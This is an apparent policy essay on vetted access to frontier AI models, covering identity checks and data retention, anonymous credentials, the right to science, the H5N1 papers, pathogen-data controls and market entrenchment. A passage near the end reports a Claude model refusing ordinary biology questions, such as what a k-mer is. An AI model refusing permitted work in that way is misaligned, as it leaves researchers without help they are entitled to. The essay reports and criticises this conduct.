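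The European Commission had recently proposed a package to build up Europe's own AI tools and computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Latin America, Southeast Asia and the Gulf states already had their own language models. Much of this work began before June, so it can't all be a reaction to the directive, but the directive gave supporters of such projects a good example of why they wanted them.

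Building a frontier model takes years and a lot of money, so many customers will find it easier to download one. RUSI reports that Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most downloaded on Hugging Face, and that Singapore's national programme builds on it. It also reports that Huawei markets the Chinese model DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America. These choices predate the directive or have other causes, such as price, and RUSI does not say how many customers switched because of the directive.

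Even so, the restriction clearly gives users an incentive to switch to other models, which works against its purpose. If the hospital in Lyon moves from Claude to a Qwen model on its own computers, Anthropic can no longer monitor how the hospital's staff use AI or close an account that someone abuses.

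## Privacy and anonymity under identity checks

The hospital in Lyon would gain some privacy by moving to a Qwen model, because nobody would ask its engineers for identity documents or keep a copy of their questions. Vetted users of ChatGPT and Claude usually have to accept both. Mara, the bank's analyst, will hardly mind, since her employer already knows who she is. Leila, who protects Iranian exiles in Berlin from state hackers, has more to lose if someone connects her name to her work.

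### An identity check, step by step

Suppose Leila applies for Daybreak Blue, the only tier for which OpenAI takes applications from individuals. The process goes roughly like this:

1. She registers at least two secure ways of signing in. One must be a physical security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. OpenAI then switches off passwords and emailed or texted codes for her account.
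2. She photographs a government identity document. Her Iranian passport probably won't do, because OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* limits identity checks to documents from supported countries, but a German residence permit should.
3. She may have to take a selfie. Software turns the face in the selfie and the face on the document into two sets of measurements and compares them.
4. Persona, the outside firm that handles the check, helps to establish whether she is a real person doing real security work. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, this includes the "know your customer" checks that banks use and signals such as the health of her device.
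5. OpenAI decides. Passing the identity check doesn't guarantee approval.
6. The approval belongs to that account. If Leila later removes her only qualifying key, she can lose access, and OpenAI makes her verify her identity again.
7. From then on, automated systems watch for misuse.

OpenAI announced that the security key rule would start on 1 September 2026, and later gave existing members until 1 October. The key holds a secret, called a passkey, that never leaves the device. When Leila signs in, OpenAI sends a random number, the key signs it, and OpenAI checks the signature, so there is no password for a fake login page to steal. This helps protect her from Iranian hackers, and OpenAI mentions journalists and political dissidents among the people with most at stake. The key protects her account from intruders, but it does not hide her name from OpenAI.

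OpenAI began checking organisations earlier. In 2025 it started requiring a government ID from developers who wanted to use some of its models, and each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, as IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* reported. The current rule allows one account or organisation per person, which makes it harder for someone OpenAI has banned to return under another name.

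Anthropic also uses Persona. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, organisations have to give their registered name, address and number as well as the applicant's photo ID.

### What the companies keep

The images of users' documents and faces stay on Persona's systems, where Anthropic can view them, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on the images and not to share them with anyone else unless the law requires it. It also decides how long Persona keeps them, but doesn't specify the period on its help page.

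Anthropic also keeps a record of what Leila types, to catch misuse spread over many requests. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of reviewers can read them in cases such as an automated warning, and each time they do, the access is recorded in a log they can't alter.

| Record | Who holds it | For how long | According to |
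|---|---|---|---|
| ID and selfie, Anthropic's check | Persona | A period that Anthropic sets | Anthropic |
| ID and selfie, ChatGPT's age check | Persona | Up to 7 days after verification | OpenAI |
| Prompts and answers, OpenAI's service for developers | OpenAI | Up to 30 days by default, longer if the law or safety requires it | OpenAI |
| Prompts and answers, Fable and Mythos | Anthropic or a cloud provider | 30 days by default, longer if Anthropic's systems flag them | Anthropic |

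OpenAI's help pages for Daybreak give no retention period for identity documents. Persona's terms, as quoted by a user in the OpenAI forum thread *We need to talk about org verification*, allow it to keep facial measurements for up to three years after a person's last contact with Persona, depending on its client's instructions. The seven-day retention period for age checks shows that Persona can delete documents much sooner.

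Keeping documents longer exposes more people in a data breach. If 10,000 people a year go through a check and Persona deletes their documents after seven days, it holds about 190 people's documents at any time. If it keeps them for three years, it holds 30,000 people's documents, more than 150 times as many.

Identity documents collected for these checks do get stolen. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers had compromised a customer-service contractor and might have obtained photos of government IDs from about 70,000 users. The contractor used the photos to review appeals from people who disputed Discord's decision about their age. Appeals are a good remedy for people wrongly excluded, but they also give a company a reason to keep documents it could otherwise delete.

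No comparable leak of documents from OpenAI's or Anthropic's checks seems to have come to light. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) mentions a 2025 breach at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, that exposed the names and email addresses of OpenAI customers. In February 2026, researchers found the code for a Persona dashboard for government clients on an open server. PiunikaWeb (2026) repeats their claim that the software can report people directly to the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, but this doesn't establish that anyone reports AI users this way.

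### Who gets more privacy

The 30-day rule caused trouble for companies with confidential information. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt them. In September, after talking to more than 100 business customers, Anthropic let eligible ones use Fable 5.1 without retention until its system for monitoring records on customers' own infrastructure is ready. The 30-day rule still applies to everyone else and, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, also covers the 5.2 models.

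OpenAI previewed a similar system in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Software looks for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests, and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a problem. They don't see the text unless the customer chooses to share it in an appeal.

So a company can look for patterns of misuse without letting its staff read everything. But mainly large customers have obtained this arrangement. Daybreak approval doesn't include zero retention, and an individual in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has to accept retention. The bank can keep Mara's work away from Anthropic's staff, but Leila probably can't do the same for her files, which could show a hostile government which exiles have vulnerable phones. This inequality reflects bargaining power rather than the danger involved. If the private system is safe enough for a bank,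 the companies should explain why they can't offer Leila a smaller version.

### Reading without being watched

David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, argued in a 2015 report to the Human Rights Council that encryption and anonymity give people the privacy they need to form opinions and express them. He recommended that governments not require people to identify themselves to use online services. He accepted that criminals also use anonymity to hide, and allowed restrictions that are set out in law and proportionate.

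In *Intellectual Privacy* (2015), the American legal scholar Neil Richards argues that people need to read, think and talk to those they trust without being watched, because new ideas start out half-formed and sometimes embarrassing. People who are watched, he says, will keep to safe subjects. His argument seems to apply even more to AI models than to libraries. A library record shows that Leila borrowed a book on spyware, but her prompts would show whose phone she was worried about and what she suspected.

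Some people have reason to fear a record of who they are and what they asked. A journalist may want to analyse a file that a source received, to see whether it is government spyware. A woman who thinks her husband has put tracking software on her phone needs similar help, and may not want to send a photo of her passport from that phone. In biology, someone might ask about the effects of a poison because she is afraid she has been given one, or because she is writing a novel. None of these people is a security professional or a scientist, so they are unlikely to go through vetting for a single question.

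### Whether surveillance changes what people read

Jonathon Penney, a Canadian legal scholar, looked for evidence in Wikipedia traffic in *Chilling Effects* (2016). In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency, and many people learned how much internet traffic the agency could watch. Penney used the US Department of Homeland Security's list of words to look for on social media to choose 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban. He tracked their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, covering 17 months before the revelations and 15 from June 2013 on.

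Average monthly views fell by about 20%. A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead if traffic was already falling, so Penney fitted a model of this form:

Views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since June 2013

Here "after" is 0 before the revelations and 1 from then on, c measures any sudden jump, and d measures any change in the trend. He found both a sudden drop in traffic and a change from a rising trend to a falling one. The drop was larger for the articles that people in a separate survey considered most sensitive, and a set of popular articles on other subjects showed no similar break.

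The drop may partly have other causes. Interest in terrorism depends on the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised views shortly before the break. Fighting in Gaza had done the same for the article on Hamas in November 2012, though Penney still found a drop after leaving that article out. His counts also omitted visits from mobile phones, which more people were using, so some of the missing readers may have just switched devices. But that wouldn't easily explain why views of the most sensitive articles fell most. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches over the same events and also found a fall in searches that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Together, the studies make it likely that surveillance puts some people off reading, but the 20% figure is rough.

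It is harder to draw conclusions about vetted AI from Wikipedia, because Wikipedia's readers did not have to prove their identity. A named user might be more cautious than they were, or less cautious because she has permission to do the work. Nobody seems to have measured this.

### The case for accountability

Penney's finding also supports identity checks to some extent. If innocent people avoid a subject because someone may be watching, some criminals probably will too. A verified name also helps the police after an attack and makes a ban harder to evade.

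An identity check should be judged partly by how many honest people it deters for each attacker it deters. Suppose that, in the previous example of 100,000 applicants, ten of them malicious, having to show a document deters 5% of the honest people and half of the attackers from applying. That is about 1,000 honest people for each attacker. These people are in addition to those whom vetting wrongly refuses, and they are even harder to notice because they never apply and so don't appear among the refusals.

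People who worry about misuse can also answer Kaye and Richards by arguing that the claim to use a dangerous capability anonymously is weaker than the claim to speak or read anonymously. Anonymous speech has to persuade somebody before it does anything, and listeners can argue with it or ignore it, while a working exploit breaks into a computer whatever the computer's owner thinks.

This seems right, but an AI model's answers are text, and some are closer to speech than to a tool. An explanation of how a well-known flaw works belongs with Richards's books, while code that attacks a named company's server does not. A filter that treats both as "cybersecurity" makes people give up their anonymity even to read the explanation.

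Identity checks deter a curious student more than they deter an intelligence service with false papers. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that criminals can take over the computer of a user who has already passed the check. OpenAI's hardware key makes it harder to steal a login, but it doesn't help much once an attacker controls a computer on which the user has signed in.

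### Proving a fact without giving a name

OpenAI may not need to know who Leila is. It may need to know only that a competent body has checked her and that it hasn't banned her before. Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on anonymous credentials, which can prove facts like these without a name. For Leila, one could work as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a professional association, checks her documents and her record once.
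2. Her phone creates a secret number. The issuer signs a statement such as "vetted security researcher, valid until the end of 2027" and ties it to that number without seeing the number.
3. When she asks for access, OpenAI sends a random challenge.
4. Her phone answers with a proof that she holds a valid signed statement. It doesn't send her name, her secret or the signature.
5. OpenAI checks the proof against the issuer's public key and learns only that the statement is true.

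A method that Claus Schnorr published in 1989 lets people prove that they know a secret without revealing it. As an example with small numbers, suppose Leila's secret is 7. She publishes the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23, which is 13. She then picks a random number, 5, and sends OpenAI the remainder when 2⁵ is divided by 23, which is 9. OpenAI replies with a challenge, 3, and she answers 5 + 3 × 7 = 26.

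OpenAI can now check that 2²⁶ and 9 × 13³ leave the same remainder, 16, when divided by 23. The answer 26 doesn't reveal the 7, because OpenAI doesn't know the 5 that she added. With numbers this small, OpenAI could find the 7 by trial and error, so real systems use enormous ones. An anonymous credential applies the same idea to the issuer's signature, but she sends different values each time, so OpenAI can't recognise her by a fixed number like 13.

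The body that issues the credential still sees Leila's documents and can wrongly refuse her. If it has vetted only three exiles in Berlin, proving that she is one of them nearly identifies her. Her payment card, her internet address or a client's name in a prompt can also identify her.

She could also lend the credential to a friend. Storing the secret in a security key prevents copying, but she can still hand over the key. A partial remedy is to have her secret produce a fixed pseudonym for each service. OpenAI could then recognize her when she returned without learning her name, notice if she seemed to be in two places at once, and ban her if she abused the tool. But it could also link together everything she did on its service, though not to what she did on other services.

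Cancelling a credential while preserving anonymity is harder. If every credential has a visible serial number that OpenAI checks against a list of cancelled ones, OpenAI can track Leila by that number as easily as by her name. If OpenAI asks the issuer each time, the issuer learns when she uses the model. She can instead prove that her number isn't on the list without showing it, but her phone then has to keep up with every change to the list. Some designs let a third party reveal a user's name after serious misuse. This restores accountability, but a government could pressure the third party to identify users.

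Neither company seems close to using this. Both refuse digital IDs, including mobile driving licences, and require the physical card, which reveals everything printed on it.

### How much identification each risk justifies

Explaining a published security flaw or a stigmatised illness carries too little risk to justify asking for the user's name. The company can still monitor and close an account without knowing whose it is.

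For the defensive work that Daybreak Blue covers, it is reasonable to require a security key and proof that the user is one real person whom the company hasn't banned. An anonymous credential with a fixed pseudonym would be enough. Until the companies accept one, Persona should delete identity documents within days and keep only the result. This milder measure already works for age checks, so it is hard to call longer storage necessary.

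It is fair to require users who write exploits to put their names on file, because victims may need the police to find an attacker. An outside body could hold the names separately from the prompts and release one only on evidence of serious misuse. Leila could then do her work without OpenAI's staff or a thief in its systems learning who she is. She would still have to trust that body and the courts that can give it orders.

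The case for anonymity is weakest in pathogen design. A reviewer has to examine the project and the laboratory, which is hard to do without learning who runs them. Most virologists already publish under their own names, so they would lose less than Leila by identifying themselves. It may also be reasonable to keep records for years, since an engineered virus could appear long after someone designed it. But the company's staff still don't need to read a virologist's unpublished research unless something in it raises an alarm.

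## The right to science and freedom of inquiry

A virologist who gives an AI company her name, employer and project details, and still gets a refusal, may object that science is a human right. She would be correct, but that right includes several separate claims, and the refusal affects some of them far more than others.

### What the treaties protect

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". The Declaration isn't a treaty, but the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) is. Under Article 15, the more than 170 states that have joined the Covenant recognise everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and promise to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters,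 signed the Covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, so the Covenant doesn't bind it.

These provisions are short and vague. The fullest official interpretation is the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020). As Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann point out in *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, the comment isn't binding either, so its influence depends on whether states and courts accept it as legitimate.

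The Committee thinks the right covers doing science as well as benefiting from it. The English version of Article 27 uses the word "share", but the French, Spanish and Russian versions use words that mean "participate". The right also covers amateurs, so a community laboratory that fails OpenAI's vetting has some claim under it. Scientists should be free to choose their aims and methods, work with colleagues abroad and, in principle, publish what they find. Everyone should have an open opportunity to take part, without discrimination.

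The Committee accepts the precautionary principle, which calls for action against unacceptable harm even before the science is certain. But it applies the principle more broadly to the uses of science than to research itself. Under Article 4 of the Covenant, a limit on research must have a basis in law, promote the general welfare in a democratic society, and be compatible with the nature of the right. The Committee adds that the state must choose the least restrictive means and that the burdens must not outweigh the benefits, which is close to the proportionality test. Limits on the content of research carry a "strict burden of justification".

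Article 4 requires limits on research to have a legal basis, which is awkward for AI restrictions. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic acted voluntarily, with no legal rules behind it, when it blocked five research efforts that could have supported biological weapons. A government that privately pressed a company to block virology would be limiting research without that legal basis.

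### What a refusal takes away

The right to science combines three claims that people often run together:

| Claim | What the virologist would be claiming | What refusing her an AI model does |
|---|---|---|
| To pursue a question without interference | That nobody forbids or punishes her research | Usually little, since she can work on it by other means |
| To use the best instruments | That she gets the most capable model | Denies it directly |
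| To share in results | That she and everyone else can learn and benefit from what scientists find | May delay useful results |

A refusal clearly infringes only the claim to the best instruments, which is in general the weakest of the claims. No astronomer has a right to use the James Webb Space Telescope. Astronomers request several times as many hours as it has, and most accept this arrangement because a committee judges their proposals on scientific merit. This comparison supports the virologist's claim to a fair assessment. It doesn't explain why she should be refused, though, because telescope time is scarce, whereas an AI company that refuses her on safety grounds doesn't free up the model for anyone else.

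The claim to instruments would get stronger if AI took over more of the research. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes an AI assistant, which helps with tasks such as searching the literature, from an "AI Scientist", which forms hypotheses, runs experiments and revises its hypotheses based on the results. A virologist without an assistant works more slowly, but if AI Scientists came to make most of the discoveries in her field, she might have no realistic way to pursue her question without one.

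### Who has to respect the right

The Covenant binds states, so OpenAI can't breach Article 15, but a state can by letting a company interfere with people's rights. The Committee's examples of interference include preventing access to knowledge and discriminating against people. It wants states to make big technology companies check how they affect human rights, and to regulate what multinationals under their control do abroad. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) also ask companies to respect human rights, but nobody can enforce this in court.

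A company's refusal to share its own model seems different from preventing access to knowledge. A virologist who is refused access can still read every published paper, and she would be no better off if the company had never built the model. This defence is weaker if she has few alternatives, or if the company turns away scientists from particular countries without a safety reason. A government that orders the refusal can't use this defence, because it is restricting research itself.

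### Error, criticism and surprise

John Stuart Mill made the classic argument for free discussion in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people who silence an opinion assume they can't be wrong about it. Everyone loses a chance to correct a mistake if the opinion is true, or the clearer understanding that comes from arguing against it if it is false. Mill thought we could justifiably act on a belief only if others had been free to try to disprove it.

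This applies to the companies' own beliefs about danger. In cremieux.xyz's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complains that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological risk but has shown little public evidence of competence in biology. Whether or not the criticism is fair, outside scientists can properly test claims about risk only if some of them can use the models without the blocks.

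Mill was less permissive about acts than about opinions. He would let a newspaper print that corn dealers starve the poor, but would let the state punish someone for telling this to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. He opposed requiring a medical certificate from every buyer of poison, because this would make poisons expensive and sometimes impossible for honest buyers to get. He preferred that sellers record the buyer's name, address and purpose. A similar record would be a milder alternative to advance approval for much of dual-use biology, but a poor safeguard against a pandemic, because knowing who started one would not stop it.

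Another argument for free inquiry is that nobody can predict which research will matter. In the 1960s the microbiologist Thomas Brock studied bacteria in Yellowstone's hot springs because he was curious about life at high temperatures. One of them later provided the heat-resistant enzyme that made PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, practical. Brock could not have told a reviewer about this use in advance. Vetting that approves only projects with an obvious benefit would therefore exclude some of the best research.

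Unexpected results can also be dangerous. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally created a mouse virus that killed even some vaccinated animals. The unpredictability of research is therefore a reason not to make scientists promise a benefit, but it doesn't justify failing to look for danger.

### Kitcher and Bostrom on limits

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that there is no unlimited right to free inquiry. He thinks Mill cared most about people's freedom to choose and pursue their own idea of a good life, so Mill's arguments can't be used to defend research that takes this freedom away from people who are already badly off. He has in mind research into whether some groups are naturally less able than others. Prejudice leads people to overrate the evidence for such differences, so the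 research can do harm even when its results are weak. Scientists may therefore have a duty not to do it. But Kitcher opposes banning it, partly because people would think the authorities were hiding the truth.

Kitcher objects that a ban on studying inherited ability could strengthen the prejudice it was meant to weaken. This objection applies less well to pathogens, because a block on pathogen design may work even if people resent it. His proposal for setting research priorities is more useful here. He thinks they should be the ones citizens would choose together if they were well informed and took each other's needs seriously. For virology, this means that people who need vaccines and people who might die in an engineered pandemic should count, as well as virologists.

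The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. One kind is a "data hazard", such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. Another is an "attention hazard", where the facts are already public and the danger comes from pointing out which ones matter. The idea of an attention hazard weakens the common objection that an AI model only repeats published information, because a model can help a novice by picking out the few papers that matter from millions.

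Refusals can create an attention hazard too. If a model discusses a hundred laboratory methods and refuses to discuss one, an attacker learns which method worries the company. This is a reason to block somewhat more than the dangerous material, though not most of biology.

It is also risky to let each scientist decide alone what is safe to publish. Suppose ten laboratories independently make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is:

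1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg later called this the "unilateralist's curse". They recommended that people in this position give weight to the others' views before acting alone.

### The bird flu papers

The hardest real case began in 2011, when Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

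In December 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The government would find a way to give these details to scientists with a good reason to want them. In effect, the board proposed trusted access to two papers. The following month, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but it lasted about a year.

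Nobody found a workable way to share the missing details. Partly for this reason, a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, attended mostly by flu experts, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the American board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, supporting full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper abroad. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

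The US government then introduced closer oversight of dual-use research, and from 2014 to 2017 it paused funding for experiments that might make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous. Supporters of the work say surveillance teams learned from the papers which mutations to look for in wild birds. Critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch doubt that mutations reliably predict which strains will cause a pandemic. Nobody is known to have used the papers for an attack, but fourteen years could easily pass without one even if the risk were fairly serious.

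The outcome doesn't tell us much about AI, though people sometimes cite it as a victory for open science. The plan for restricted access failed largely because nobody could carry it out, and AI companies already have a way to give some users more access than others. Unlike publication, access to a model can also be reversed, because a company can stop answering questions at any time. On the other hand, the board knew what the two papers contained, but a company that opens a model to virologists can't read all the answers in advance.

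Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals has come up again with AI. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) lists it among the cases that Anthropic disclosed in September. An advisory board spent months on the H5N1 papers, debated them with outside scientists and published its recommendations. Anthropic made its decision privately and relied on automated classifiers for much of it.

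### A proposal to restrict new pathogen data

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February, proposed restricting some of the data used to train biological AI models. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. This seems to overstate their support, since they endorsed the general idea of using data controls to prevent misuse, after a conference on the future of biotechnology.

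The proposal sorts data into five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The highest covers data that could teach a model how to make a likely pandemic virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. Only newly created data would face restrictions, because nobody can withdraw what is already online. At the upper levels, approved researchers would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data and receive only results that pass a check. Researchers in England already analyse health records in much the same way.

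There is some evidence that a narrow restriction on viral data would work. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of the training, and the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. The companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), reports that further training on human viruses improved Evo 2's performance. Leaving data out therefore offers limited protection while anyone else can download the data and train the model on them. But Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, a narrow restriction may not be enough. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers it an open question how broad the controls need to be.

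Bloomfield and colleagues have taken more care over fairness than the AI companies have. According to Newsmax, the *Science* article recommends that governments ensure biosecurity concerns "do not exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or nations". The companion paper proposes a publicly funded secure platform that small laboratories could use, guaranteed deadlines for decisions, and appeals to an independent body. It cites the US National Institutes of Health's system for human genetic data as an example to avoid, because committees can take months and scientists find it difficult or impossible to appeal.

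Poorer laboratories could still be at a disadvantage. The platform would charge fees to cover its running costs, and the detailed plan is written for the US Congress. A laboratory in a poor country might collect samples from an outbreak, be unable to post the data freely, and then have to pay to analyse similar data on an American computer. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology makes a related point about AI models in a *TIME* report relayed by the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, saying that it is harder to define who counts as a legitimate researcher outside American institutions.

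The other problem is outbreaks, during which the proposal would lift restrictions. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the question of whether a panel could do this fast enough. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and companies were designing vaccines from it before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to act before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. It might be better to automatically open data on any virus newly found spreading among people, and let the panel close access again if it finds a specific danger.

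### Frustrating but right?

Many biologists' complaints about AI concern much more ordinary work. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher says Claude Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short stretch of DNA of a fixed length) the same week it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. In September he and a colleague, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, asked several models about a way to remove human DNA from patients' samples, which makes it easier to identify the microbes causing an infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and Quick scored its answer 75%. He gave 85% to the best answers from two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and DeepSeek's answer cost five cents.

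One question graded by one judge can't establish which model is best at biology. But the refusal happened regardless of the grading, and it's hard to see what it protected, since anyone could get a good answer elsewhere within minutes.

Vesti.bg reports that James Diggans, who is responsible for biosecurity at the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, finds refusals frustrating but thinks they are the right decision. His industry already screens its customers, so he may find such restrictions more natural than an academic would. He was also responding to a different kind of example, in which chatbots won't say which mutations make the COVID-19 virus spread more easily. One can agree with him about that and still think that Opus should explain what a *k*-mer is. Much of the apparent disagreement is about where to draw the line, and blocking harmless questions makes even well-placed restrictions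 harder to defend.

### How strong the scientist's claim is

A scientist has a strong claim to pursue a question without interference, but an AI company rarely violates that claim by refusing her access to a model. Her claim to use a particular model is weaker, and is mainly to a fair and timely assessment of her project, with a way to correct mistakes. It still counts for more than an ordinary customer's wish to buy a product, because other people depend on what she discovers.

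A researcher's claim to use a restricted model is strongest when no other tool will do, but the danger of giving her access is often greatest then too. If DeepSeek can answer her question just as well, a refusal does her little harm and protects nobody. If only the restricted model can do the work, a refusal may end her project, but it may also keep the capability from an attacker who has no alternative. The company that controls access therefore has to consider what she wants to do with the model as well as how powerful it is.

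A scientist should get access to help with ordinary biology, because there is almost no reason to restrict it. For methods that virologists use to make vaccines but that someone could misuse, she should get access once a reviewer has checked the project and the laboratory, and an underfunded laboratory should get help to meet the conditions. If a government requires the restriction, it should set out the rules in law and let her challenge a refusal in court.

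A company may refuse to help with work intended to make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily, even if the scientist is honest and has a good reason. Fouchier and Kawaoka had a serious scientific question, but a third of the US biosecurity advisory board voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in full.

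## Whether restricted access entrenches powerful firms and institutions

When one virology laboratory gets a restricted model and another doesn't, the second may lose future opportunities as well as its current project. The first can publish sooner, win the next grant and show a stronger record when it applies for the next model. Critics of vetting worry that this will happen across whole industries and entrench firms and institutions that are already powerful, making them harder to challenge.

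To show that restricted access entrenches large firms, a critic must show that the restriction caused their advantage, not just that the approved firms are large and successful. Large firms would gain from a powerful model even if everyone could use it, because they have more staff and can pay for more computing. In a hypothetical example, large security firms win 60% of contracts. Their share rises to 75% after a developer gives them a restricted model, but it would have risen to 70% if the developer had released the model to everyone. The restriction then accounts for only 5 of the 15 percentage points, and even those count as entrenchment only if they last after small firms get the model.

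Nobody seems to have measured these shares for any restricted model. There is some evidence, of uneven quality, on how restriction could favour large firms.

### A head start in repairs and products

The launch partners of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's first programme, included twelve major technology firms, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft (Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*). *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes the initial group as heavily weighted toward large US firms. Ee and Kraprayoon are not hostile to the idea, since they had proposed small coalitions of this kind a year earlier.

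Anthropic had a respectable reason to choose large companies as partners. A repair protects more people when the software has more users, and the companies whose software has the most users are usually big. Anthropic also partnered with the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports widely used free software, and this reason explains that choice better than favouritism does.

Early access gave the partners two advantages. Early repairs to Apple's software protect its customers, and nobody should object to that. But a security company can also use the months before its rivals get the model to build a better product and sign up customers, which mainly benefits the company.

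How long this second advantage lasts depends on how hard it is for customers to switch. Suppose security contracts run for three years and their end dates are spread evenly. Only a ninth of them come up for renewal during a four-month head start, so approved vendors can take at most that ninth from their rivals. The rivals can compete for those contracts again three years later. But if a new restricted model arrives every four months, the approved vendors have the better tool at every renewal.

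Anthropic has since added partners and opened two verification programmes to organisations that apply, so the original group no longer has exclusive access to these models. The advantage Glasswing gave that group therefore looks more temporary than permanent. But the later programmes also have requirements, which some organisations can meet more easily than others.

### Requirements that cost everyone the same

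Lawyers, insurance and insider-threat monitoring cost roughly the same whether a firm has two employees or twenty thousand. If meeting the conditions for access costs $50,000 a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 12.5% for a two-person firm that takes in $400,000, so the small firm may do without the model even though it would pass every check.

Some ways of getting access are open only to certain kinds of customer. Individuals like Tomas, the freelance security researcher, can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, while Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos in a scanning tool without being vetted. OpenAI tells developers that access to its restricted models depends on "the approved organization and project". Mara, the bank's analyst, would therefore lose her access if she left to start a competing firm, which would give her a reason to stay.

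These rules are probably the clearest case of restriction favouring large organisations, because anyone can read them and see which applicants will struggle to meet them. It is harder to say how many small firms they have kept out, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish approval rates by size of applicant.

### What licensing does to a market

Economists have long studied a similar problem, which they call regulatory capture. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit and influence how officials run it. One of his examples was American aviation, where the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

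His explanation was that a few people with a lot to gain organise better than many people with a little to lose. Suppose a rule earns ten firms $5 million each and costs 50 million customers $2 each. The customers lose $100 million, twice what the firms gain. But each firm will readily hire a lobbyist to gain $5 million, while hardly any customers will write to a politician to save $2.

The theory applies most directly where officials choose the users. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that the US government approved preview customers for GPT-5.6 one by one. A bank with an office in Washington can ask for a place on such a list more easily than Tomas can. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement, so in that case the industry did not get the regulation it wanted.

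Stigler's theory fits the companies' own programmes less well. When established doctors run a licensing board, they can gain by keeping out new doctors, who would compete with them. OpenAI usually gains by letting applicants in, because they are customers. Its commercial incentive to exclude an applicant is strongest when the applicant is also a competitor.

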